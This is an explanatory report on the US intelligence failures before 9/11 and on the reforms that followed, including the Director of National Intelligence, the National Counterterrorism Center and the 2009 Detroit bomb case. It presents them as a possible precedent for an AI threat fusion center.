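# US fusion centers and post-9/11 information-sharing reforms as a precedent for AI warning

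## What the 9/11 Commission said had gone wrong

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist organization al Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States and killed nearly 3,000 people. Several American agencies had held information about some of the hijackers for months, and about two of them for more than a year and a half, but nobody had combined it in time. Congress and the president responded by overhauling how the government combines and shares information about threats.

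People who worry about artificial intelligence now look to the post-9/11 information-sharing reforms as a model. Signs that an AI system has become dangerous, or that someone is misusing one, may be scattered among companies, testers and agencies, so that nobody sees them all. The Director of National Intelligence, an office created after the attacks, has led the White House task force on AI since October 2026, and a July 2026 proposal calls for an "AI threat fusion center". Whether the reforms are worth copying depends partly on what problem their designers meant to fix and whether they had identified it correctly. The designers relied mainly on the July 2004 report of the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, the bipartisan panel usually known as the 9/11 Commission.

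### Secrecy, the wall and warning before 2001

The intelligence community is the group of US agencies that collect and analyze intelligence. It had 15 members in 2004, according to *How to Do It?*, chapter 13 of the 9/11 Commission's report. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyzes all kinds of material. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications. Parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is also a police force, belong to the community too. In 2001 George Tenet, as Director of Central Intelligence, ran the CIA and was supposed to lead the other agencies, but he did not control most of their money or choose most of their senior managers.

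Officials classify information by the damage its release would do. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level, but under the "need to know" rule they can see a particular secret only if their work requires it. Agencies restrict the most sensitive material further, to compartments open only to a short list of people. Agencies often need to protect the source, because anyone who reads a transcript of a phone call also learns that someone was listening.

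Fusion means combining information from several sources to learn what no single source shows. Warning is a judgment that harm may be coming, delivered to someone who can act on it in time. Analysts distinguish strategic warning, which covers the kind and scale of a danger, from tactical warning, which covers a particular attack at a particular place and time.

A further barrier separated intelligence work from criminal investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces it to a determination to stop the government from spying on people in the United States. Congressional inquiries in the 1970s had exposed FBI surveillance of political figures, including Martin Luther King. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get a court's approval before surveilling foreign agents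 inside the country. Judges read the act as covering only searches whose "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to get around an ordinary criminal warrant. After the espionage case against the CIA officer Aldrich Ames in 1994, Justice Department lawyers worried that prosecutors had come too close to breaking that rule. The 9/11 Commission recounted in *Counterterrorism Evolves* that Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures in July 1995. The barrier became known as "the wall", and within the FBI it separated agents on intelligence cases from agents on criminal ones.

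### The Mihdhar and Hazmi case

In late 1999 the NSA was analyzing communications tied to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that was linked to the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa. Its analysts learned that men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January 2000, and suspected they were part of "an operational cadre". The NSA could have used its own database to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi. With that name, the State Department could have found that he had a US visa. But the NSA saw its role as serving other agencies and waited for them to ask, which none did, according to the 9/11 Commission staff account *Three 9/11 Hijackers*.

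CIA officers had better luck with Khalid, whom they identified as Khalid al Mihdhar. They obtained a copy of his Saudi passport, which held a valid US visa. His visa application listed New York as his destination. On January 5, 2000, an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's Bin Ladin unit read the cables about this and, at about 9:30 a.m., began drafting a message to FBI headquarters and the FBI's New York office. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives the fullest account of what happened to that message.

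The OIG found from computer records that at about four that afternoon, a CIA desk officer attached a note to the draft saying to hold off for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later, the same officer cabled CIA stations abroad that the FBI already had Mihdhar's travel documents. Investigators found nothing to corroborate that. In mid-January the FBI agent asked the deputy chief whether the message was a "no go", and the CIA could later find no reply. Everyone interviewed about the draft said they did not remember it, and the OIG could not determine why the CIA never sent it. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) gives a more mundane explanation, that the message was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing.

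The FBI's leaders did hear about the Malaysian meeting. They also heard that the CIA was in the lead and would tell them if anything came up that concerned the FBI, as the visa did.

On January 8 Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok. The request to watch for them reached Bangkok too late, and they disappeared there. On January 14 the head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit was still telling his superiors that officials were tracking the travelers. The next day Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles. In early March the CIA learned that Hazmi had taken that flight, and again no one is known to have told the FBI. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that between January and March 50 to 60 people, including officers on rotation from the NSA and the FBI, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel.

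The two men settled openly in San Diego, using their own names to rent an apartment, open bank accounts and get driver's licenses. Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. According to the OIG, they became lodgers of an FBI informant in May 2000, and the informant's handler said he heard only their first names and did not follow up. Mihdhar left the country that June.

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, describes more missed chances in 2001. In January an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI identified a man known as Khallad in photographs from Kuala Lumpur. Khallad had helped direct the October 2000 bombing that killed American sailors on the destroyer USS *Cole*. The identification linked Mihdhar to Khallad, but the FBI's *Cole* investigators did not learn of it until after September 11. On June 11 officials from both agencies met those investigators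 in New York and showed them surveillance pictures from Malaysia. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's trip to Los Angeles. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new visa two days after the meeting and landed in New York on July 4.

An FBI analyst posted to the Bin Ladin unit finally made the breakthrough while going through old cables, which a CIA official had asked her to do in her spare time. On August 21 she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi and saw at once what it meant. Immigration officials confirmed the next day that Mihdhar had come back into the country. On August 24 both names went onto TIPOFF, the State Department's terrorist watchlist, more than nineteen months after the CIA had first seen Mihdhar's visa.

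FBI headquarters then asked its New York office to find Mihdhar, but marked the request "Routine", which gave the office 30 days. One of the *Cole* investigators wanted to join the search. An analyst at headquarters told him that the wall forbade it because he worked on criminal cases, and that he had to destroy his copy of the request. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she was wrong, because he could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* case and the NSA had approved giving him its information. The search therefore went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and who sent an inquiry to Los Angeles on September 11.

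The Commission's staff doubted that watchlisting the two men earlier would have stopped the attacks. Neither man was a pilot, and al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. The men were added to TIPOFF on August 24, but it was not connected to the aviation authorities' no-fly list, so the entry did not keep them off domestic flights. The staff thought the greater loss was the chance to follow them. In December 2000 Hazmi joined up with Hani Hanjour, who would pilot one of the planes, and the pair later met other hijackers in Virginia, so patient surveillance in California might have led investigators to much of the plot.

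The FBI had two other leads that summer. On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and to New York about the number of suspicious men attending flight schools in Arizona, and proposed contacting such schools across the country. No manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attacks. Williams was thinking of bombs on aircraft, and the 9/11 Commission did not believe that a prompt response would have uncovered the plot, though it might have made the FBI quicker to take the next case seriously. In mid-August, agents in Minneapolis had Zacarias Moussaoui arrested for overstaying his visa. He knew little about flying and was paying to learn to handle a Boeing 747. The agents suspected a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters did not think they could tie him to a foreign power, as the 1978 act required. Tenet was briefed on the arrest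 on August 23, under the title "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but the acting director of the FBI did not learn of it until September 11.

### The Commission's diagnosis

The 9/11 Commission concluded that the underlying problem was that no one managed the case. Nobody could draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks at home and abroad, track them, and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. The Commission thought it too narrow to describe the problem as a failure of information sharing, "watchlisting" or "connecting the dots", because such labels "describe the symptoms, not the disease." The agencies had sometimes cooperated, but the Commission distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define the problem together from the start and plan what to do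 about it.

The distinction fits the Kuala Lumpur episode well. The CIA asked for help tracking the travelers and mostly got it, city by city. No one was assigned to ask where the men might go after Bangkok, although one of them was carrying a US visa. When the Commission asked who had been responsible, the head of CIA operations said everyone involved had been. The head of the al Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to tell others what to do.

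Under "need to know", the holder of a secret has to judge in advance who will need it. This failed with the CIA analyst in New York because the *Cole* agents could not explain their need for facts they had never heard of. Officials who disclosed too much also risked criminal, civil or internal penalties, while, as the Commission wrote, "There are no punishments for not sharing information." The Commission wanted a "need-to-share" culture instead, in which holders of information would feel a duty to get it to others who could use it.

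The Commission proposed two practical changes. First, officers should separate a report's content from its sources and methods as they write it, and put the most shareable version first, so that as many people as possible can read some form of it. (Agencies already had a similar device, the tear line.) Readers who need more could then ask for it, and the system would record the request. Second, agencies should change how their databases are connected. They used a hub-and-spoke pattern, in which each agency's database served its own people. The Commission wanted a decentralized network in which each agency would keep its database but others could search it, with controls on particular pieces of data rather than on entry to the whole system. It also said the rules should tell officials plainly both what they may do and what they may not.

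This would probably have helped in the spring of 2001. Before the New York meeting, an FBI analyst searched a shared intelligence database for background on the photographs. She found NSA reports, with restrictions on passing them to criminal investigators, but nothing on the visa or the flight to Los Angeles, because the CIA had never circulated its reports on the tracking. The problem in January 2000 was different. FBI agents working in the CIA's unit had opened the cables, and one of them understood the visa well enough to write it up, but the OIG found that they had no authority to pass the information on without the CIA's permission, even by telephone. The unit was effectively an early fusion office, but putting people from two agencies in one room had not settled who could release information.

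The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) identifies failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Failures to pass on information fall under management, so they are only part of one of the four. The policy failure was that two administrations never seriously considered attacking al Qaeda's sanctuary in Afghanistan with anything like the force used later. The failures of capabilities included an FBI that could not connect what its field agents knew to national priorities, and an aviation agency that was weak at acting before an attack.

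Imagination sounds like the vaguest of the four failures, but the Commission was most specific about it. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers had developed a method for guarding against surprise attack: think through how an enemy might strike, list the telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect intelligence on those signs, and set up defenses or at least an early warning. The Commission wrote that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied them to an attack with a hijacked plane. If it had, the Commission argued, analysts would soon have seen that the terrorists' hardest problem was finding a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and they would have added flight training to the list of signs. Analysts would then have been looking for information like the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest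 when it came in.

### Four rival explanations

An older explanation of surprise attacks is that misleading evidence obscures the real warnings. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter separated signals, the evidence that points to the coming attack, from noise, the evidence that points elsewhere. The 9/11 Commission quoted her observation that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings before it. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, supported her point when he testified that a warning of suicide hijacking would have been one more speculation among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. The argument fits the Phoenix memo, whose author had a different kind of attack in mind, but it fits the Mihdhar case much less well. The Commission's staff raised the objection about hindsight and rejected it for Mihdhar,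 because al Qaeda was then the government's top security concern and analysts rated the sources behind the lead among their best. The lead was also clear enough that an FBI agent started writing about it within hours of reading it.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist, blamed the agencies' inability to adapt. In *Spying Blind* (2007), she argued that the CIA and the FBI had kept the structures, incentives and habits of the Cold War long after the threat had changed, despite repeated recommendations to reform. By her count, only 35 of the 340 recommendations for improving intelligence made between 1991 and 2001 had been fully carried out. Much of the record supports her. In December 1999, less than a month before the Malaysian meeting, the CIA reminded its offices abroad of their duty to watchlist suspected terrorists. Scores of people then read about two such suspects and did nothing, and the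 CIA Office of Inspector General concluded that "there was no coherent, functioning watchlisting program." At the FBI, careers depended on arrests and convictions, which long intelligence investigations might never produce. The bureau named counterterrorism a top priority in 1998, but two years later it still had twice as many agents working on drug enforcement as on counterterrorism, according to the 9/11 Commission. Zegart's account mostly complements the Commission's, but it also suggests that the agencies may absorb the next reform without changing much.

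Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, attacked the Commission's remedy in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He argued that some surprise attacks will succeed however a government arranges its agencies, and that the Commission's narrative did not support its call for more central control. A reorganization is costly, and a more centralized system may lose the diversity of views that catches mistakes. Much of the Mihdhar case supports him. The failures included a draft that no one released, a "Routine" label and an analyst's misreading of the rules, none of which obviously calls for a new director over 15 agencies. The CIA's inspector general also found no "single point of failure." But Posner's argument is weak on the NSA, which had the missing name on file and believed that looking it up was someone else's decision. That was a fault in how the government had divided the work. A clearer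 assignment of responsibility would have mattered there, though it is debatable whether that takes a new institution or only an order.

The last objection came from Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, who held that the intelligence community had given strategic warning and that the Commission had undersold it. The 9/11 Commission's own evidence partly supports him. A National Intelligence Estimate, the community's most formal joint assessment, predicted in July 1995 that terrorists would attack inside the United States, and named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points. Both presidents told the Commission that they had understood Bin Ladin to be a danger. But the 1997 update gave Bin Ladin only three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda, although new information had by then shown that he led a terrorist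 group of his own. The community produced no further estimate on terrorism before the attacks, so the government never had to decide, in response to one, whether it faced a nuisance or a war. The Commission also quoted Pillar himself, who had written some months before September 2001 that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around "catastrophic" terrorism. He was right that the community had given warning, but it is less clear how strong that warning was, and the summer of 2001 is the best period for judging it.

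### Warning without response

Beginning in the spring of 2001, threat reports rose to their highest level since the millennium alert. On June 28 Clarke wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security advisor, that he and analysts at four agencies expected a major attack or series of attacks in July. Tenet later said that "the system was blinking red." Some doubted the threat, and the deputy secretary of defense wondered whether Bin Ladin was merely studying American reactions. The United States still responded vigorously abroad. The Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain, the embassy in Yemen closed, and operations against al Qaeda cells involved about 20 countries.

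Very little happened at home. On July 5, officials from the immigration service, the aviation agency, the Coast Guard and other domestic agencies attended a briefing on the threat. Most recalled being told not to pass the information on, which they took to mean that they could not alert their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could send out but never got one. The 9/11 Commission found that agencies working overseas had a playbook for such alarms, while the domestic agencies had none and no one told them to write one. The intelligence agencies were watching for foreign threats abroad and the domestic agencies were waiting for evidence of sleeper cells at home, so no one was looking for foreigners coming in to attack the United States.

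President George W. Bush had asked several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. The CIA answered on August 6 with an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" in the President's Daily Brief, a short set of articles for the president and a handful of senior officials. It was the brief's 36th article that year on Bin Ladin or al Qaeda and the first about a possible attack on American soil. Most of it was history, but near the end the analysts mentioned suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks", including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. They added that the FBI was conducting about 70 investigations related to Bin Ladin.

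Bush told the Commission that he had read the article as historical and had found the 70 investigations heartening. The CIA had taken that figure from the FBI, and nobody checked what it was based on. The White House did not call a meeting about a possible attack in the United States. The version of the brief that went to a wider group of officials the next day did not mention hijackings. The Commission found no sign that the president and his top advisers discussed the domestic threat again before September 11.

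The article was a weak tactical warning because it gave no date, target or method and recommended no action. It was clear enough as a strategic warning, though, and it reached the president, the only reader who could have ordered every domestic agency to act. He said he would have acted if his advisers had told him there was a cell in the country. Within three weeks of the article, FBI and CIA analysts knew that two al Qaeda suspects had entered the United States, but nobody working on that lead connected it with the alarm among senior officials.

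The government had shared information better in the last weeks of 1999. After Jordan arrested 16 terrorists and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border, information reached even local police and airport managers. The 9/11 Commission attributed this partly to existing worry about computer failures at the new year and partly to publicity. The arrests were on the evening news, so everyone knew what to look for, whereas in the summer of 2001 nearly all the reporting was secret. Yet the message about Mihdhar's visa stalled at the CIA during the earlier alert, on January 5, 2000.

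## The Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center

The 9/11 Commission wanted someone to manage cases like Mihdhar's from start to finish. It proposed a National Intelligence Director to run the intelligence community, and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) where people from different agencies would analyze terrorism together and plan what to do about it. President Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, 2004. The Act created both, but gave them less power than the Commission had asked for. Five years later, several agencies already had information about a man when he boarded a plane to Detroit with a bomb.

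### What Congress gave the director

Before 2004, the Director of Central Intelligence had three jobs: running the CIA, advising the president and managing the other intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission found that the third job usually got too little attention. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), Tenet later wrote that there was a strong case that the three jobs were too much for one person. In 2004, Congress gave the CIA its own director and gave the other two jobs to a new Director of National Intelligence (DNI), supported by an Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

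The Commission had proposed a more powerful director, who would have received the national intelligence budget directly, distributed it to the agencies, and approved the nominees to lead them. The director would have had three deputies, each also running part of the intelligence community: the head of the CIA, a senior Pentagon official, and an official from either the FBI or the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Commission wanted the director to work from the Executive Office of the President, with a staff of several hundred.

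The main obstacle was the Pentagon, which controlled the NSA, the agencies that run spy satellites and interpret their pictures, and, by the usual estimate, about 80 percent of intelligence spending. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up the bill in November 2004 because he feared that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan would lose control of intelligence they needed in battle. Congress passed it after adding a clause that the DNI's powers must not "abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. Secretaries of defense could cite that clause to resist a DNI's demands.

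The Act lets the DNI "develop and determine" the National Intelligence Program, the budget for intelligence that serves the whole government. The secretary of defense decides the separate military intelligence budget, and the DNI participates. Money from the national program still reaches the agencies through their departments. The DNI can move some of it during the year if the White House budget office approves. Without the department head's consent, the total moved must be less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of the agency's funds, and the move cannot end a purchasing program.

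The DNI sets priorities and directs what the agencies collect and analyze, although the secretary of defense keeps some of this authority under arrangements the two agree on. The DNI can transfer staff between agencies for up to two years, following procedures worked out with the departments, and can send up to 100 people to a new intelligence center in its first year. A department needs the DNI's agreement before it fills certain posts, such as director of the NSA, but the Pentagon only has to consult the DNI when choosing the head of its Defense Intelligence Agency. The DNI cannot fire any of these officials.

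The DNI can set an agency's priorities but has limited means of making it commit people and money to them. Had the post existed in the winter of 2000, the director could have made al Qaeda travelers heading for the United States a priority for the CIA and the NSA. If either agency had assigned too few people, the director could only have tried persuasion, fought slowly over the next year's budget, or appealed to the president. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar, told the House committee in May 2026 that the Commission's co-chairs had called the DNI's authority over budget and personnel "lamentably ambiguous" in 2011, and that their complaint arguably still held.

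### How the counterterrorism center works

In 2003, before the Commission reported, Bush set up the Terrorist Threat Integration Center under Tenet to merge and analyze all the agencies' intelligence on terrorist threats. An executive order of August 27, 2004 turned it into NCTC. That December, the Act established the center in law and placed it under the DNI. The president appoints the center's director, subject to Senate confirmation.

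Most of the center's staff have traditionally come on loan from the CIA, the FBI, the Pentagon and other agencies, and they keep their access to their home agencies' computer systems. An FBI analyst and a CIA analyst can therefore work on the same case and each search files the other cannot open. This resembles the CIA's old Bin Ladin unit, where FBI agents read CIA cables they had no authority to pass on. But Congress made NCTC the government's primary organization for analyzing and integrating terrorism intelligence, so its analysts do not have to show why they need to see it. The systems remained separate, however, and analysts still had to think of searching them.

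NCTC also keeps the government's central database of known and suspected international terrorists, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). An agency that comes across a suspect sends NCTC the name and whatever else it knows. NCTC's watchlisting office enters the person in TIDE and decides whether the information is strong enough to nominate them for the terrorist watchlist, which the FBI-led Terrorist Screening Center maintains. That center reviews the nomination and sends extracts of the watchlist to the agencies that check travelers. The most important extracts at airports are the Selectee List, for passengers who get extra screening, and the No Fly List. In late 2009 TIDE held about 550,000 people and the No Fly List fewer than 4,000. This system was an improvement on August 2001, when the State Department's watchlist had Mihdhar's and Hazmi's names but the aviation authorities'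 list did not.

The center's analysts write assessments of terrorist groups and several daily summaries of current threats, and they hold video conferences with other agencies. The CIA still does its own all-source analysis of terrorism, mainly to support its operations abroad. The government kept this overlap so that one set of analysts might catch what the other missed.

The Commission cared most about the center's planning. NCTC draws up plans that assign roles to the agencies, but under the Act it "may not direct the execution of counterterrorism operations." The Commission had not wanted it to command operations either, but did want it to track how agencies carried out the plans and to follow through on individual cases. It also wanted the center's director to have a say in who led the agencies' counterterrorism units, which Congress did not grant. The House committee concluded that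 NCTC never took on the full operational role the Commission had envisioned. *Fusion Center Challenges* (Salvatore, 2018), a naval officer's thesis, also found that the center's biggest difficulty was its partnerships with other agencies, which is unsurprising because it depends on them for staff and information and cannot give them orders.

The Act excludes intelligence "pertaining exclusively to domestic terrorists and domestic counterterrorism", for which the FBI remains responsible. This exclusion reflects the same fear of spying on Americans that had produced the wall. NCTC's remit covers an American who plans an attack for the Islamic State, but not one who plans the same attack out of hatred of the federal government and has no foreign connection. Hoffman called the restriction "a dangerous anachronism" in his testimony. The House committee would not go that far, because letting the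 center hold more data also puts Americans' privacy at risk, and it left open where the right balance lies. The rule is awkward to apply because investigators often can't tell whether a plot has a foreign connection until they have looked into it.

### The Christmas Day bomb

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off an explosive hidden in his underwear as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam approached Detroit. The device caught fire but did not explode, and the crew restrained him. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, was behind the plot. John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, led a quick review, and the White House (2010) published a summary of it in January 2010. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010),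 published in May, gives the fullest list of mistakes.

The clearest warning came from Abdulmutallab's father. On November 18 he went to the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, and told officers that his son might have fallen under the influence of extremists and was planning to travel to Yemen. Embassy officials reported this to Washington and recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. But reviewers at CIA headquarters and in NCTC's watchlisting office decided the information justified only an entry in TIDE. ASIS (2010), the security professionals' association, reported that Dennis Blair, then the DNI, told senators the information had not met the standard for any watchlist. The Senate committee thought the reviewers had read the standard too rigidly. The reviewers did not believe they could give extra weight to a recommendation from the field, even one based on a father's fears about his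 own son.

Abdulmutallab also had a valid US visa. The State Department searched for one after his father's visit but misspelled his name and concluded that he had none. The Senate committee found that a search allowing for near matches, or one using his passport number, would probably have found it. Even if the department had found the visa, according to the White House review, it would have revoked it only if the intelligence agencies had first put him on the watchlist. The Senate committee disagreed, saying that the department had its own authority to revoke visas and already had enough information to do so. The department was waiting for the intelligence agencies to assess him, and they were doing so without knowing that he had a visa.

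The remaining fragments of intelligence came from Yemen. Days after the attack, the New York Times reported that the NSA had intercepted al Qaeda members there talking about using a Nigerian for an attack. The White House confirmed only that several agencies had information about AQAP's plans and about a man later believed to be Abdulmutallab, most of it gathered between mid-October and late December. The NSA did not pursue opportunities to collect more, and although it had partially identified him, it did not nominate him for TIDE. Senators Feinstein and Bond, who led the Senate committee, said that some CIA material and signals intelligence "never reached the proper places." The CIA did not circulate a key report until after the attack. The committee recommended that such work continue when staff leave on temporary assignments, which suggests that a staff absence contributed to the delay.

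Reports from Yemen described a plot but gave only part of a name. Abdulmutallab's father had given the government the full name without describing a plot. Each lead looked weak alone. Analysts could have connected them by using details from one to search for the other, and several came close. A regional division at the CIA had reports related to Abdulmutallab but not the tools to search for the rest. The CIA's Counterterrorism Center ran his name through a database that contained the key reports, but searched too narrowly to find them. An FBI analyst could not open relevant reports in the FBI's own systems because someone had set up her computer profile incorrectly. NCTC's watchlisting office could have looked for more evidence against him but did not. NCTC's analysis directorate was short of staff, and nobody there had the job of tracking every sign of an AQAP attack on the United States.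 Its analysts, like their counterparts elsewhere, were concentrating on threats to Americans in Yemen.

The Senate committee counted 14 points of failure. Five were at the CIA, two each at NCTC and the NSA, and one each at the FBI and the State Department. The other three were broader: the watchlist decision, the failure to connect reports that partly identified the man, and the concentration on Yemen. The committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight, and that officials had seen these reports among thousands of others and considered other threats more pressing. That excuses an analyst who missed a partial name in December, but it does not explain why nobody at NCTC had been told to watch for an attack on the United States from Yemen, after years of concern about al Qaeda attacks on the country.

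The White House maintained that this failure was unlike September 11 because the barriers to sharing had "largely been overcome". It said the analysts who needed the reports could get them but failed to put them together. Brennan told reporters much the same, according to The Washington Times (2010). Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who had led the 9/11 Commission, agreed that the agencies' problem was now too much data. The published Senate document, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review, stated, "We respectfully disagree," and added that investigators had already identified some of the systemic errors before September 11.

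The Senate's list shows that the White House overstated its case. CIA reports were distributed unevenly, one report went out late, and an analyst could not access her own agency's files. These were all failures to get information to people who could use it, and with better distribution, more people could have spotted the connection. But analysts at the CIA and NCTC already had access to both parts of the intelligence, so the White House was right that access alone would not have been enough. A panel led by John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, was more cautious than either. It found missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds" of detection, according to *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*, a summary from the Federation of American Scientists.

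The White House found that no part of the counterterrorism community had taken charge of the threat reporting and followed it through. The Senate committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, although Congress had created NCTC largely for that purpose. The center's work overlapped with the CIA's so that one could catch what the other missed, but without a shared list of open leads and who was working on them, each could assume that the other was pursuing a lead. Most of the officials involved completed their own tasks. The embassy reported the father's visit, the watchlisters applied their standard to the report, and the Yemen analysts monitored Yemen. Someone responsible for determining whether Abdulmutallab was dangerous would have had reason to check his visa again and to ask whether he was the Nigerian in the Yemen reports.

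The most direct response to this gap was a team of NCTC analysts that the DNI's office set up to pursue threats "thoroughly and exhaustively" and identify what other agencies should do next, as the Daily Herald reported. The team still could not order those agencies to act, but it could notice when they had not. The State Department told embassies to include a suspect's visa status in their warnings. The Senate committee recommended wider access to certain counterterrorism information and stood by that recommendation when McLaughlin's panel opposed it. In 2012 the DNI and the attorney general issued guidelines that let NCTC keep data from other federal databases for longer, up to five years for information about Americans with no known link to terrorism. Analysts could then find connections that had not been visible when the data came in. But the government had missed Abdulmutallab with the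 data it already held, so his case supports the guidelines less strongly than it supports the pursuit team.

An assigned lead can still be investigated poorly. Seven weeks before the Detroit flight, Nidal Hasan, an Army major, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. FBI officers in San Diego had read his emails to Anwar al-Awlaki, a radical cleric in Yemen, and had sent a lead to the bureau's Washington office. An officer there looked into it on the last day of a 90-day deadline and decided within hours that Hasan was not a threat. The San Diego officers thought the inquiry was thin but let the matter drop. No one was clearly entitled to reject the answer as inadequate, and a commission under William Webster, a former FBI director, later recommended a formal policy on which office owns such a lead.

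### The House review of 2026

The House Intelligence Committee (2026) released the most recent official assessment of the whole reform on August 31, in time for the 25th anniversary of the attacks. It did so in Shanksville, Pennsylvania, where one of the hijacked planes had crashed. Republicans and Democrats worked on the assessment together for a year, led by Elise Stefanik and Josh Gottheimer. They interviewed people individually and held classified and unclassified briefings, two public hearings with expert witnesses, and a discussion with families of people who died in the Shanksville crash. They examined what had become of each of the Commission's main recommendations on intelligence and made 20 recommendations of their own.

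| The Commission's recommendation | What happened | The committee's judgment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A National Counterterrorism Center | Adopted in 2004, without the full operational role | Effective, and should stay within ODNI |
| A single head of national intelligence | Adopted in 2004 | The right decision, but the DNI's management is inconsistent, the office has grown too large and presidents often rely on someone else |
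| Publish the total intelligence budget | Adopted in 2007 | A clear success at no significant cost to security |
| A center on weapons of mass destruction | Adopted in 2004, then largely absorbed into other offices in 2025 | The community must keep its expertise on the subject |
| Leave domestic intelligence with the FBI | Adopted | Correct, though abuses of surveillance call for close oversight |
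| Replace "need to know" with "need to share" | Still in progress | Much better than in 2001, with some worrying reversals |
| Move the CIA's paramilitary work to the Pentagon | Rejected | Congress should debate it again |
| Strengthen oversight by Congress | Partly adopted | Still too fragmented |
| Track foreigners' entry and exit by fingerprint or face | Still in progress | Mostly working for entry, unfinished for exit |

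The committee's broadest claim is that the reforms have largely achieved their main purpose of helping to prevent another attack on the scale of September 11. The evidence for this is fairly weak. There has been no such attack, but there had been none before 2001 either, and the government also took many other measures after the attacks, including invading Afghanistan and strengthening cockpit doors. The committee itself gave some of the credit to luck, alert citizens and foreign police. It also pointed out that the public rarely hears about plots that NCTC helped stop, which is probably true but means that outsiders cannot check the center's record.

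The committee was more persuasive when it criticized a structure it wanted to keep. It thought the DNI needed more control over budgets to integrate the intelligence community, and it proposed giving the DNI full budget authority under the president's direction. It found that presidents choose their own favorites regardless of who is legally the principal adviser. Some have preferred the CIA director and others the DNI, which can leave the agencies unsure who leads them.

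The committee reported that agencies have recently been writing more analysis that they share with their own leaders but not with other agencies, and that some have created new compartments to win jurisdictional battles. It also warned that small but important facts can still remain in operational messages that never become formal reports, as happened with the CIA's cables about one of the hijackers. These habits have persisted despite a new director, a new center and two decades of instructions to share, which lends support to Zegart's view that agencies absorb reforms without changing much.

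The committee also found that the lessons of counterterrorism had not spread to other kinds of intelligence. Its main example was counterintelligence, which means catching and thwarting foreign spies. ODNI has a National Counterintelligence and Security Center, but no agency has a duty to share counterintelligence with it, and the committee recommended that ODNI consider creating such a duty. It also wanted the intelligence community to organize more of its work into joint teams around particular problems, and to reward agencies for results they achieve together. Copying NCTC for a new danger may be hard, since counterintelligence involves many of the same agencies under the same director, and they still have not copied the model in full. The review also made recommendations on fusion centers and on AI.

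### The cuts to the director's office

ODNI was shrinking while the committee wrote about it. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, announced "ODNI 2.0", a plan to reduce the office by more than 40 percent and save over $700 million a year. She said it had become "bloated" and distracted by work outside its mandate. She abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which looked decades ahead, and made changes to the centers that handled foreign influence and cyber threats and to the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's joint assessments. She also folded most of the center on weapons proliferation and biological threats into other parts of the office, arguing that the council already covered proliferation and that global health was not ODNI's business.

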